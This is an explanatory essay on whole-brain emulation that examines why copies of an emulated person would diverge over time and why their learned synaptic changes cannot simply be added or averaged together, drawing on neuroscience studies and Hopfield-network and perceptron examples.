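# Why copies of an emulated brain drift apart and cannot merge what they learn

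## Brain emulation, copying and the problem of shared learning

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and work as that person does. Nobody has built one for a human being, but roboticists, economists and philosophers have written about the idea since the 1980s, largely because an emulation, being software, could be copied. An emulated engineer could be copied a thousand times in an afternoon. The copies would start with the same training and memories, but each would then learn only from its own experience. After a year, each copy would have one year of new experience, and no known method could combine the thousand years' worth in one mind.

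### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may capture the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or find that it was missing. It would also hold the memory in the same form as the brain did.

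In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explained how people might make such a program without understanding the mind. ("Upload" is an older word for an emulation.) Researchers would first learn how each kind of small brain unit, such as a cell or a synapse, changes its state as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and build a model of the whole brain in a computer. Hanson compares this to porting software. A programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without knowing how the program works. The result could be a working mind whose makers understand only its lowest level of organisation. That may be enough to run and copy the mind, but combining two minds probably requires understanding much more.

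Copying an emulation is simple. A running emulation is a very large set of numbers, which a computer can save as a snapshot of the brain's state. Any number of copies can start from the same snapshot. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulations ("ems"), Hanson (2016) estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience.

Suppose an operator takes a snapshot of an emulated accountant on Monday morning and starts two copies from it. The fork is the moment they begin to run separately. One copy spends the day on a tax audit and the other on a payroll, so by evening each has memories the other lacks. This is divergence, which also includes slower changes in skill, habits and loyalty. Merging the two copies would mean producing one working accountant who knew what both had learned that Monday. Hanson calls all the copies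 descended from one original person a clan. In the 1994 article, Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulated people might fill nearly every kind of job, so clans might be enormous.

An emulation's speed would be adjustable, because a program runs as fast as its hardware can compute each next state, whereas a living brain runs at the pace of its chemistry. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives the example of a mind on hardware with twice the serial power of a brain, which might experience two seconds of subjective time (time as the mind experiences it) for every one of ours. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range that reaches at least a million times above and below the human rate. Fast copies could therefore drift far apart within a day. At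 a thousand times human speed, two copies that fork at breakfast would each have more than a year of separate experience by supper.

### How a brain keeps what it learns

Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses. The strength of a connection, called its synaptic weight, determines how much a signal from one neuron affects the other. Learning changes these weights, strengthening some connections and weakening others depending on the recent activity of the neurons they join. Over longer periods, a brain also grows new connections and prunes old ones. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million detected synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron.

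A day's experience changes a great many of a brain's synaptic weights, most of them slightly, and those same weights also serve other memories and skills. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, a speculative paper about joining minds, call this distributed synaptic memory. It means that a day's learning can't be copied on its own to another brain, as a file can be copied to another computer. Sotala and Valpola say that minds built this way could share what they learn only if someone combined the synaptic changes each had undergone. They also note that long-term memories form first in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and gradually settle in the cortex. The paper takes these points from neuroscience, where distributed storage is the textbook view, and reports no experiments of its own.

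The difficulty seems to lie in interpreting what a copy has learned rather than in the quantity of information. Bostrom cites one estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, far less than a cheap phone, and what one copy learned in a week would be small by that measure. An operator could compare the copy with its snapshot and list every weight that had changed, but would not know which changes held the audit and which held a conversation over lunch, or what any of them would do in another copy that had changed in other ways that week. Sotala counts the transfer of skills among the advantages of digital minds, but only to the extent that skills come in self-contained modules, which is far from obvious for human skills.

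### Where brain emulation stands

All claims about emulated people are projections, because research has so far reached only about the scale of a fruit fly's brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals. The largest human sample mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 neurons. Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) presents the largest brain map yet, which covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord and has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, but says that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach". Even a mouse brain would be much harder to map than a fly's. Schons's *Building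 Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million to image one and a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, though better software has since cut the need for checking. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible. The closest thing to a running emulation may be a replica of 139,255 fly neurons, which the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 steering a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica has no rule for changing its synapses and so cannot form a memory.

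That last gap matters more here than the neuron count, because two copies of the Eon fly, which cannot learn, would never differ in what they had learned. The problem of shared learning arises only for an emulation that keeps changing as a brain does, and an emulated human worker would have to keep changing for years. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on how much their connections can change, from not at all to full plasticity with growth and pruning, and on how long they can learn, from no learning to learning over years. Knowledge of how real circuits learn is also at an early stage. By Januszewski and Jain's account, the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate covers a portion of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish.

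### Bostrom's list and its exception

Bostrom, a philosopher, put the problem most compactly in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Five advantages come from hardware, such as faster components and room for more of them. The other five come from software, and three of these concern copies.

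The simplest advantage is duplicability. A digital mind can fill the available hardware with exact copies, while a human child takes years to raise and inherits none of what its parents learned. Another is goal coordination. Human groups waste effort because their members want different things, and Bostrom thinks a "copy clan" of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid this. The advantage that early emulations would lack is memory sharing. A billion copies of an AI program could synchronise their databases from time to time, so that every copy knew whatever any copy had learned in the previous hour. Bostrom adds that direct transfer of memories needs standardised formats, which not every pair of machine minds would share, and that it "would not be possible among first-generation whole brain emulations".

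An emulation would therefore have the first of these advantages in full but lack memory sharing. It is less clear whether its copies would keep their goals coordinated, and Bostrom does not discuss this. The copies in a clan have the same goals because they are nearly the same program. Synchronising every hour might well keep them that way, but copies that cannot synchronise drift apart, and their goals may diverge as they do.

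The lack of standardised formats, the reason Bostrom gives, cannot be the whole obstacle for copies of one person. Two strangers' brains encode the same fact in different cells, but two copies have identical formats at the fork, down to the last synapse, and their formats must still be very close an hour later. Either the shared format decays as the copies diverge, in which case the speed of the decay matters a lot, or something stops their changes from combining even while the format holds. Bostrom's parenthesis leaves both possibilities open, as well as what later generations of emulations might manage.

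### Who raised the matter

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) proposed merging the memories of copies before others raised doubts about it. In *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it should be possible to combine the memories of separate copies into one mind. Each memory would be labelled with the body in which the event had happened, much as ordinary memories carry a sense of time and place. He also expected different people to be able to merge recollections, skills and attitudes, but he gave no method for either kind of merging.

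One of Moravec's examples shows how to avoid the problem. A mind travels by laser to a neutron star, explores there, and beams itself home. If the original body has lain dormant in the meantime, it wakes with the traveller's memories, and there is nothing to merge. The problem arises only if the original has stayed active, because there are then two versions of the person with different memories of the interval.

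Hanson was more cautious in 1994. He wrote that two copies would be identical at the moment of copying and would then diverge with their experiences. He mentioned merging distinct copies only once, near the end, among the things people might do after they had learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. By then, he wrote, the era of uploads would be over. This follows from his premise that people can build emulations only by porting brains they do not understand. While that remains true, they cannot change much of what those brains contain.

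Later authors mostly kept Hanson's assumption and worked out its consequences. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, treated divergence chiefly as a threat to shared values, one that copies could avert by consenting to deletion after a limited time. Sotala and Valpola observed in 2012 that most earlier work had treated uploads as basically separate minds with no special means of passing new information to each other, and they proposed linking brains directly to overcome this limit. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson again assumed that no one could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. He filled much of the economy with copies made for one short task, whose learning is then discarded.

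Moravec and Hanson disagree less than they appear to. Neither had any evidence about merging, since there was nothing to test it on, and neither thought it would always be impossible. They differ over how well people will understand the brain by the time they can copy one. Moravec imagines uploaded people freely changing their own programs to delay boredom and enlarge their short-term memory, while Hanson imagines emulations that run without anyone understanding their inner workings.

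### Three claims to keep apart

It is easy to run three claims together here, and they need different evidence.

Copies of an emulated brain are bound to diverge at least a little, like copies of anything that learns, because different experiences will give them different memories. It is uncertain how fast the differences grow, and whether they are limited to memories of events or spread to skill, judgement and loyalty.

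The claim that nobody can merge what diverged copies have learned could mean that no method is known, which is true today, or that no method could exist, which none of these authors says. For now, the evidence has to come from neuroscience and from artificial neural networks, which also store learning in weights and which researchers can try to merge.

The remaining claim, that this limits what a population of copies can do together, does not follow from the other two. Humans diverge from birth and have never been able to merge what they learn, yet they run hospitals and build aircraft by talking, writing things down and training each other. Compared with a human workforce, a clan of copies loses nothing by having separate memories, and it starts with far more in common. It is at a disadvantage only compared with Bostrom's billion programs that synchronise every hour. The size of that disadvantage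 depends on how much of what a worker learns can be put into words and how long another worker takes to absorb it.

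## How identical copies come to differ

Suppose an operator takes a snapshot of an emulated engineer and starts two copies from it, both running at human speed. From then on, one copy debugs software and the other negotiates contracts. Within a second their brain activity will have very little in common, but it would probably take months before a colleague could tell them apart by how they work. The evidence is best for the first second, which neuroscientists have studied in rats and in a detailed computer model, while claims about later years are mostly inference.

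### Copies in lockstep

Two copies need not diverge at all. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs goes through the same steps every time, unless something random enters. An emulation would probably contain some randomness, because real synapses are unreliable: a signal that reaches one often fails to release any transmitter. But a program usually gets its random numbers from a generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two copies with the same snapshot, inputs and seed would therefore stay identical for as long as they ran. Engineers call this deterministic lockstep. (They would also have to make both computers do their arithmetic in the same order, since rounding errors depend on it.)

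Copies kept in lockstep are almost useless as extra workers. The second copy of the engineer would find the same bug as the first, at the same time and in the same way, so running both would only help to catch hardware faults. The second copy also could not hold its own conversation, because it would have to hear exactly what the first one heard. To get useful work from the second copy, the operator must give it a different task, or at least a different random seed so that it might approach the same bug in another way. Either change makes the copies start to diverge.

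### The first second

The closest experiment to a fork so far used a model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) ran the model, saved its complete state and resumed it twice with different random numbers. They then compared each neuron's voltage between the two runs. Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference was more than half that between unrelated runs. A faint statistical trace of the shared starting point lasted about 400 milliseconds, after which the two runs were no more alike than runs that had never shared a state. The runs diverged at nearly the same speed when the piece was embedded in a larger model of about 220,000 neurons.

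The runs diverge even without randomness. When Nolte and colleagues fixed the random numbers and added a single spike (one electrical pulse) to one neuron, the runs diverged more slowly but ended up about as far apart. A current so small that it shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds also made the runs diverge eventually. This is chaos in the technical sense, where a small difference grows until it is as large as the system allows. Giving the two engineers the same random seed would therefore not stop their brain activity from diverging once one was looking at code and the other at a supplier's face.

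Recordings from living rats also show small disturbances growing. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from neurons in the part of the cortex that handles the whiskers and found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those spikes had the same effect, the fourth round would produce more than 600,000 spikes. Activity does not grow like this in a healthy brain because inhibitory neurons limit the total, but which neurons fire when can still change throughout the neighbourhood. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus.

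None of this has to change what a copy knows or what sort of person it is. London and colleagues took their result as evidence that the cortex relies mainly on a rate code, which carries information in how often neurons fire over a stretch of time rather than in the exact timing of each spike. If so, two copies could differ in nearly every spike and still recall the same telephone number.

Other evidence suggests that the timing of neurons' firing can be more reliable. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) tracked the whisker movements of mice closely and found that neurons' responses to touch varied less than random firing would, often as little as is mathematically possible. The model of Nolte and colleagues allows for both results. When they fed the same recorded whisker signals into two runs, the voltages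 drifted apart as before, but the overall response was almost identical and a small group of neurons fired at nearly the same moments each time. The disagreement about timing matters little for copies, because on either account the brains of living people already get consistent results from noisy parts.

Memories and skills depend on synaptic weights, which one second of altered firing barely changes. But noise can still have lasting effects by changing what a copy does, and therefore what it learns. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* (2013) cites work by Houweling and Brecht reporting that rodents can notice a burst of spikes that an experimenter triggers in a single cortical neuron. So a few stray spikes might occasionally tip a close decision. If they lead the debugging copy to open one file rather than another, it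 will learn different things that morning. This hardly matters for two copies on different jobs, whose experience differs anyway, but it is how differences begin between two copies that start on the same job with the same information.

### The first day

By evening, the debugging copy knows that the bug was in how the program handled leap years, and the negotiating copy knows that the supplier will accept a later delivery date in return for a larger deposit. No experiment is needed to show that neither knows what the other learned.

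The two copies would keep diverging after they stop working. Much of the consolidation of memories from the hippocampus into the cortex happens during sleep, so on the first night each copy would store its own day's memories in a cortex that had been identical in both that morning. Synapses would also form and disappear separately in each copy, though more slowly.

But eight hours of debugging add very little skill to a twenty-year career, so the negotiating copy would be just as good at debugging the next morning. This is an inference from how slowly experienced people improve at familiar work, but it seems safe. The two would also answer questions about anything that happened before nine o'clock the same way, in slightly different words.

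### Weeks and months

Each copy adds new memories after the fork, and long recordings from animals suggest that the memories from before the fork do not stay as they were either. The neurons that carry a given memory or skill can change over days or weeks even though the animal behaves as before, a process called representational drift.

One of the clearest cases of drift comes from smell. Schoonover et al. (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, followed individual neurons in mice for weeks while presenting the same neutral odours. They trained a simple classifier to identify the odours from the first day's neural activity, and after 32 days it did little better than chance. According to *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* (2024), smelling an odour every day halves the rate at which the neural response to it drifts.

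In a much larger study of the sense of place, *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 110,000 neurons in six mice that walked a figure-eight maze in up to 14 sessions over 47 days. They compared the pattern of activity at each spot in the maze between sessions. The correlation averaged 0.47 between neighbouring sessions and 0.12 between the first and the last. It fell exponentially, to 37% of its starting value in about 9.5 sessions, or roughly 33 days, and the fitted curve showed no sign of levelling off above zero.

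Peters and colleagues offer a reason why the mice did not get lost. The activity at each spot in the maze can be treated as a point with one coordinate per neuron. If x and y are the points for two different spots, weeks later they have moved to about Rx and Ry, where R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that is the same for every spot. R leaves distances unchanged, so the distance from Rx to Ry equals the distance from x to y, and the map keeps its shape even though different neurons come to encode it.

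Each copy of the engineer would undergo its own rotation. Suppose both drift at the mouse's rate, at random and independently. The similarity between the copies is then the product of each copy's similarity to the snapshot, so they diverge from each other twice as fast as either diverges from the snapshot. Their similarity to each other falls to 37% after about 17 days, compared with 33 days for each copy's similarity to the snapshot. Nobody has measured this, because there are no two copies of a brain to compare. Both copies would still remember their old office perfectly well, but the memory would be in increasingly different cells, which matters a great deal for any attempt to merge them.

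The assumption that copies drift independently is the weak point, because it depends on what causes drift. If synapses change at random, copies will drift in unrelated directions whatever they do. If experience affects the direction of drift, copies with similar experiences might drift partly together, but a copy that debugs code and one that negotiates would not. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) describes a model in which drift requires changes only in how readily each neuron fires, not in synapses. Copies that drifted this way could use different neurons for the same memory while their wiring stayed much the same.

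*Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) attributes part of the measured drift to changes in the animal's state, such as how alert it is or how much it runs, so some of it may not be true drift. Peters and colleagues checked for this by recording each mouse's position, speed, acceleration and the force it applied, and removing whatever these could explain. The decay slowed from 9.5 sessions to about 11.4 but did not disappear.

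Drift is also uneven. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021) reports that the same neuron can respond stably to some images while its response to natural scenes changes. In the hippocampus, *Hippocampal OLM interneurons regulate CA1 place cell plasticity and remapping* (2025) finds that representations of new surroundings drift faster than those of familiar ones. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (2024) cites several studies in which a stable group of neurons keeps carrying a memory. It is quite possible, then, that two copies would keep using the same cells for some of what they had in common but not for the rest.

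It may be possible to reduce drift. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025), in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, suppressed a class of cells that feed into the hippocampus's main output region while mice revisited familiar virtual places. Drift in that region fell markedly. They also found that drift was concentrated around the transitions between episodes and did not build up steadily during each one. An operator could suppress the same cells in an emulation with a line of code. But neuroscientists think these cells help an animal tell similar experiences apart, so the copy might start confusing one day's meeting with the next. It is also unclear whether every emulation would drift. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. If the process behind drift is not one of them, an emulation could leave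 it out, and its copies would lack this source of divergence.

### Animals that start with the same genes

The best available evidence on how far two copies would come to differ in behaviour is indirect and comes from animals that start life with the same genes, because recordings of neurons cannot show this. Freund and colleagues did the best-known experiment in 2013, and Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints it with notes. They kept 40 inbred female mice together for three months in a large enclosure with many things to explore, where 20 antennas tracked a radio tag in each mouse. They used the signals to calculate each mouse's "roaming entropy", which is high if a mouse spreads its time evenly over the whole enclosure and low if it keeps to a few spots. They kept a running total for each mouse over four 24-day periods, and the variance among these totals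 grew by a factor of 22 between the first period and the last.

That number is less dramatic than it looks, because it comes from a running total. Even if every mouse had kept to its own fixed level of roaming, its total after four periods would be four times its first score, and the variance between mice would have grown sixteenfold. It is more telling that a mouse's roaming in the first period did not reliably predict how fast its total rose afterwards, so most of the final differences had arisen during the experiment. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023) instead averaged the nightly scores of 38 mice within each of four blocks over 12 weeks, and the differences between mice still grew.

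The brains differed too. In both studies, the mice that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus, and roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation. This is only a correlation, and the new neurons could as easily have caused the roaming as resulted from it. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice living in a rich environment with 40 in standard cages and found that the rich environment increased variability in only some traits.

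Mice that live together also influence each other, so it is hard to tell whether they became different by themselves. The Amazon molly avoids this problem. It is an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother and can live alone from birth because they need no parental care. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf raised some mollies in separate compartments from birth and let others live in groups for the first 7 or 28 days. At seven weeks, they tested each fish four times in an open tank. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far the fish swam, and living in a group had made no detectable difference.

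In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds of daylight for their first 70 days of life. On the first day, individual differences already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Fish that were fast at the start tended to be fast ten weeks later, and the gaps between individuals widened steadily.

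*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for four weeks. Half of the tanks received water that carried the scent of a predator. Individuality increased with age in both groups, and the scent did not affect how large it was. But differences between mothers accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and differences between individual fish for only 6%. For time spent near shelter, mothers accounted for 2% and individuals for 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of mothers, but they studied only eight mothers and far fewer young. Clones evidently differ from the start, and some of what looks like individuality on day one is something non-genetic that their mothers passed on.

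Two copies made from one brain snapshot start out much more alike than two clones. Genes guide how a brain grows, but they do not fix the strength of each synapse, and chance events before birth leave two clones with different brains before either has seen anything. Copies from one snapshot are identical at the fork and share decades of learning. Their age may also slow their divergence. Laskowski and colleagues found that the older a fish was, the better its behaviour predicted its behaviour five weeks later. If people are similar, two middle-aged copies should drift apart more slowly than two newborn clones.

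On the other hand, the experimenters made their animals' lives as similar as they could, whereas an operator makes copies to give them different work. Freund and colleagues and Laskowski and colleagues both suspect that a small difference in behaviour leads to different experiences, which make the behaviour differ more. That mechanism also applies to copies of an emulated brain, but the speed at which the animals diverged does not.

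### One year and ten years

After a year of 250 eight-hour working days, each copy of the engineer has about 2,000 hours of practice that the other lacks. The debugging copy recognises at a glance kinds of fault that the negotiating copy would have to work out. The negotiating copy has learned when a silence means refusal, but is out of practice at programming. They have different colleagues and have picked up different turns of phrase. All this is inferred from what happens to people who change jobs. If the mouse figures held for human memories, hardly any overlap would remain after a year in the cells that carry drifting memories, because a year is about eleven times the 33 days in which similarity falls to 37%. But this is a very large extrapolation from 47 days of data on mice in a maze.

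After ten years, the copies are specialists in separate professions, each with some 20,000 hours of experience. Their memories of their shared past also differ slightly, because people forget different things and a memory can change each time they recall it. The copies might sincerely disagree about what their father said at a wedding twenty years ago. They would still have the same first language, most of the same childhood memories, and probably a similar temperament, since adult temperament changes slowly. It is harder to say whether they would still want the same things or take each other's side.

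How far copies in the same job would drift apart over ten years is even less certain. Hanson expects ems to learn about their own futures by watching older copies who do the same work, which assumes that copies of one mind in the same kind of job lead similar lives. He also argues that brains become less flexible with experience, which would help keep such copies alike. The molly experiments give some reason to doubt that they would stay alike, since fish in nearly identical tanks still turned out different, but those fish had not started from the same brain.

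## Why the learning of two copies cannot simply be added together

The simplest way to merge two copies is to do arithmetic on their synaptic weights. Write W0 for the list of all the weights in the snapshot. Some time after the fork, the debugging copy of the engineer has the weights W0 + A and the negotiating copy has W0 + B, where A and B list the changes that each copy's experience has made. Both lists have one entry per synapse, in the same order, because both copies started as the same brain. There are two obvious ways to combine them:

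- adding: W0 + A + B
- averaging: W0 + (A + B)/2

Adding applies both sets of changes in full to the snapshot, while averaging takes the midpoint between the two brains.

Neither adding nor averaging always works. Suppose the office buys new keyboards whose keys sit one centimetre further to the left, and both copies learn to reach one centimetre further. If the same change in weights produces this adjustment in both, adding applies it twice, and the merged engineer reaches two centimetres further. Averaging gives the right answer. But if only the debugging copy had a new keyboard, B contains no adjustment, so adding gives the right answer and averaging gives half a centimetre. To choose correctly, an operator would have to know which parts of A and B were the same lesson, and a list of changed weights does not show this.

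### A network in which adding works

Adding does work in a well-known model of memory, the Hopfield network. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, describe it as n neurons that all connect to one another, each either active (+1) or inactive (−1). A memory is a pattern of active and inactive neurons. Storing a pattern x changes the weight between neurons i and j by

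x_i × x_j / n

which is positive if the two neurons are in the same state in that pattern and negative if they are not. To recall the memory, one starts the network in a damaged version of the pattern and updates the neurons one at a time. Each neuron becomes active if the weighted sum of the others' states is positive, and inactive otherwise. If the damage is not too great, the network settles into the original pattern.

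The weight change for a new pattern depends only on that pattern, not on the existing weights. So A is the sum of the changes for everything the first copy learned, and B is the same sum for the second copy. Adding both to the starting weights, W0 + A + B, gives exactly the weights one network would have reached by learning it all, in any order.

The merged network must still have the capacity to store what all the copies learned. A Hopfield network can store about 0.138 patterns per neuron, so one with 1,000 neurons can store about 138. Suppose the snapshot holds 100 patterns and each copy learns 15 more. Merging two copies gives 130 patterns, which is within the limit. Adding a third copy brings the total to 145, and the network can then recall none of them, not even the 100 from the snapshot. Zenke and Laborieux compare this sudden loss to the way a magnet loses its magnetism above a critical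 temperature.

The cause is crosstalk, the influence of the other patterns on each neuron while the network recalls one of them. *Analysis of Hopfield Model as Associative Memory* (2024) derives its size. The pattern being recalled contributes a signal of 1, and the others contribute noise whose variance is roughly their number divided by the number of neurons. With 130 patterns and 1,000 neurons, the noise from the other 129 patterns has a standard deviation of √(129/1,000), or 0.36, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 2.8. If the noise follows a bell curve, it pushes about 3 of the 1,000 neurons into the wrong state at the first step.

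With 145 patterns, only about 4 neurons go wrong at the first step, but *Learning About Learning* (2026) explains that beyond 0.138 patterns per neuron, a single wrong neuron can tip others, which tip still more, until the whole recall is ruined. By John Hopfield's original estimate of 0.15 patterns per neuron, which allowed for about 1% of errors in a recalled pattern, three copies would have fitted.

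Averaging does much worse in this example. It stores the 100 old patterns at full strength and the 30 new ones at half strength, so the signal of a new pattern is only 0.5. Each pattern adds to the noise variance in proportion to the square of its strength, so the variance is (100 + 29 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.107. The standard deviation is therefore 0.33 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.5, so about 63 neurons go wrong at the first step. Karandashev, Kryzhanovsky and Litinskii (2012), in *Weighted Patterns as a Tool for Improving the Hopfield Model*, worked out which patterns survive when their strengths differ. By their equations, a network of this size can recall a half-strength pattern only if it holds fewer than about 27 full-strength ones. The averaged network holds 100, so it would recall all the patterns from before the fork but none that either copy had learned since.

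If both copies learned the same 15 patterns, averaging works better than adding. Averaging stores all 115 patterns at full strength, which is within the network's capacity of 138. Adding stores the 15 new patterns at double strength, so each makes as much noise as four ordinary patterns, and the total load is equivalent to about 160 patterns. By the same equations, the network would recall the 15 new patterns and lose all 100 old ones. Real copies would learn some things in common and others separately, so either rule would store some of them at the wrong strength.

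All these figures assume random, unrelated patterns. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, defends this assumption by arguing that an efficient memory would store only what is new in each experience, and that the new parts would be nearly unrelated. The theory is also exact only for very large networks, so the limit would be less sharp with 1,000 neurons. It also allows a few wrong neurons in each recalled pattern. If every pattern had to be recalled perfectly, the limit would be N/(4 log N) for N neurons, or about 36 patterns here, and the snapshot would already hold too many.

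The Hopfield rule also wastes most of the network's capacity. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives the theoretical maximum for other learning rules as 2 patterns per neuron, about 14 times as many as the Hopfield rule can store. To approach that maximum, a rule must fit the weights to all the patterns together. The changes for one pattern then depend on which others the network holds, so an operator can no longer store that pattern in a network with different contents by adding the same changes. If brains store memories efficiently, they are probably harder to merge for the same reason.

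### Limits, forgetting and mistakes

Weights in a Hopfield network can grow without limit, but real synapses cannot. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many different strengths a synapse can have. They used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus and looked for pairs of synapses between the same two neurons. The synapses in such a pair have had the same history of signals, and they were almost the same size. Sizes across all synapses varied by a factor of 60. From this range and the small differences within 17 pairs, they concluded that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths. A later analysis, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, puts the number between 4 and 10. Either way, if one copy has already strengthened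 a synapse to its maximum, the other copy's increase cannot be added. An emulation could allow higher values, but its neurons would then receive stronger signals than any brain produces.

Limits on synaptic strength also mean that a list of changes can leave out part of a memory. In Fusi's simplest case, a synapse is either strong or weak. Suppose a synapse is strong in the snapshot, and the negotiating copy forms a memory that needs it to be strong. The synapse doesn't change, so its entry in B is zero. If the debugging copy has meanwhile weakened it, W0 + A + B makes it weak, and the merged engineer loses that part of the negotiating copy's memory.

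A memory with limited capacity has to forget, and adding the copies' changes also adds up their forgetting. Zenke and Laborieux explain that a Hopfield network can avoid suddenly losing all its memories if old patterns fade as new ones arrive. Suppose that after the fork each copy's older memories fade to 70% of their strength. Then A and B each contain −0.3 × W0. Adding them leaves the shared memories at 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 of their strength at the fork, whereas one network that learned both sets of patterns in turn would have kept 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With four copies, adding gives 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the weights push activity away from the shared memories, whereas learning the four sets in turn would have left 0.24.

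Even with a perfect method of merging, a brain would eventually run out of room. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says it is unclear whether people fill their long-term memory in an ordinary lifetime. But a thousand copies would gather a thousand years of experience in one year, and there is no reason to think one brain could hold all of it.

Much learning also depends on mistakes. The classic example is the perceptron, a single output neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Fusi describes a learning rule that raises the weights of the active inputs if the neuron should have fired but did not, lowers them if it fired but should not have, and leaves them unchanged if the response was right. Training the neuron again on something it already gets right therefore does not change its weights. The two copies with new keyboards each had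 to correct the same mistake because neither could benefit from the other's correction.

Error-driven changes can also cancel each other. For example, suppose a neuron with three inputs, a fixed threshold of 1 and corrections of 0.15 should fire when inputs 1 and 2 are active and stay silent when inputs 2 and 3 are active. The snapshot gets both cases wrong. The debugging copy sees only the first case and the negotiating copy only the second, and each needs one correction to get its own case right.

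| | Weights of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Inputs 1 and 2 (should fire) | Inputs 2 and 3 (should stay silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.80, wrong | 1.20, wrong |
| Debugging copy | 0.45, 0.65, 0.70 | 1.10, right | 1.35, wrong |
| Negotiating copy | 0.30, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.65, wrong | 0.90, right |
| Adding | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.95, wrong | 1.05, wrong |
| Averaging | 0.375, 0.50, 0.625 | 0.875, wrong | 1.125, wrong |
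| One neuron practising both | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 1.10, right | 0.90, right |

Each copy has learned its own lesson, but both merged neurons get both cases wrong, because one copy raised the weight of input 2 and the other lowered it. A single neuron can learn both cases by practising them alternately, and gets both right after two corrections for each. A merged engineer might recover in the same way, by practising what both copies had learned, but would have to repeat some of the learning.

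It is uncertain how much of a brain's learning works like this. Fusi notes that artificial networks trained to reduce their errors develop responses surprisingly similar to those of real neurons. But it is hard to see how a brain could carry out the usual training procedure, and several groups are looking for versions that a brain could more plausibly use.

Zenke and Laborieux stress that a real synapse has, besides its strength, an internal chemical state that affects how easily it will change in future, which may be how a brain protects old memories while it forms new ones. An operator would have to merge these states too. If long use has made a synapse rigid in one copy while it has stayed flexible in the other, it is hard to say what the merged value should be.

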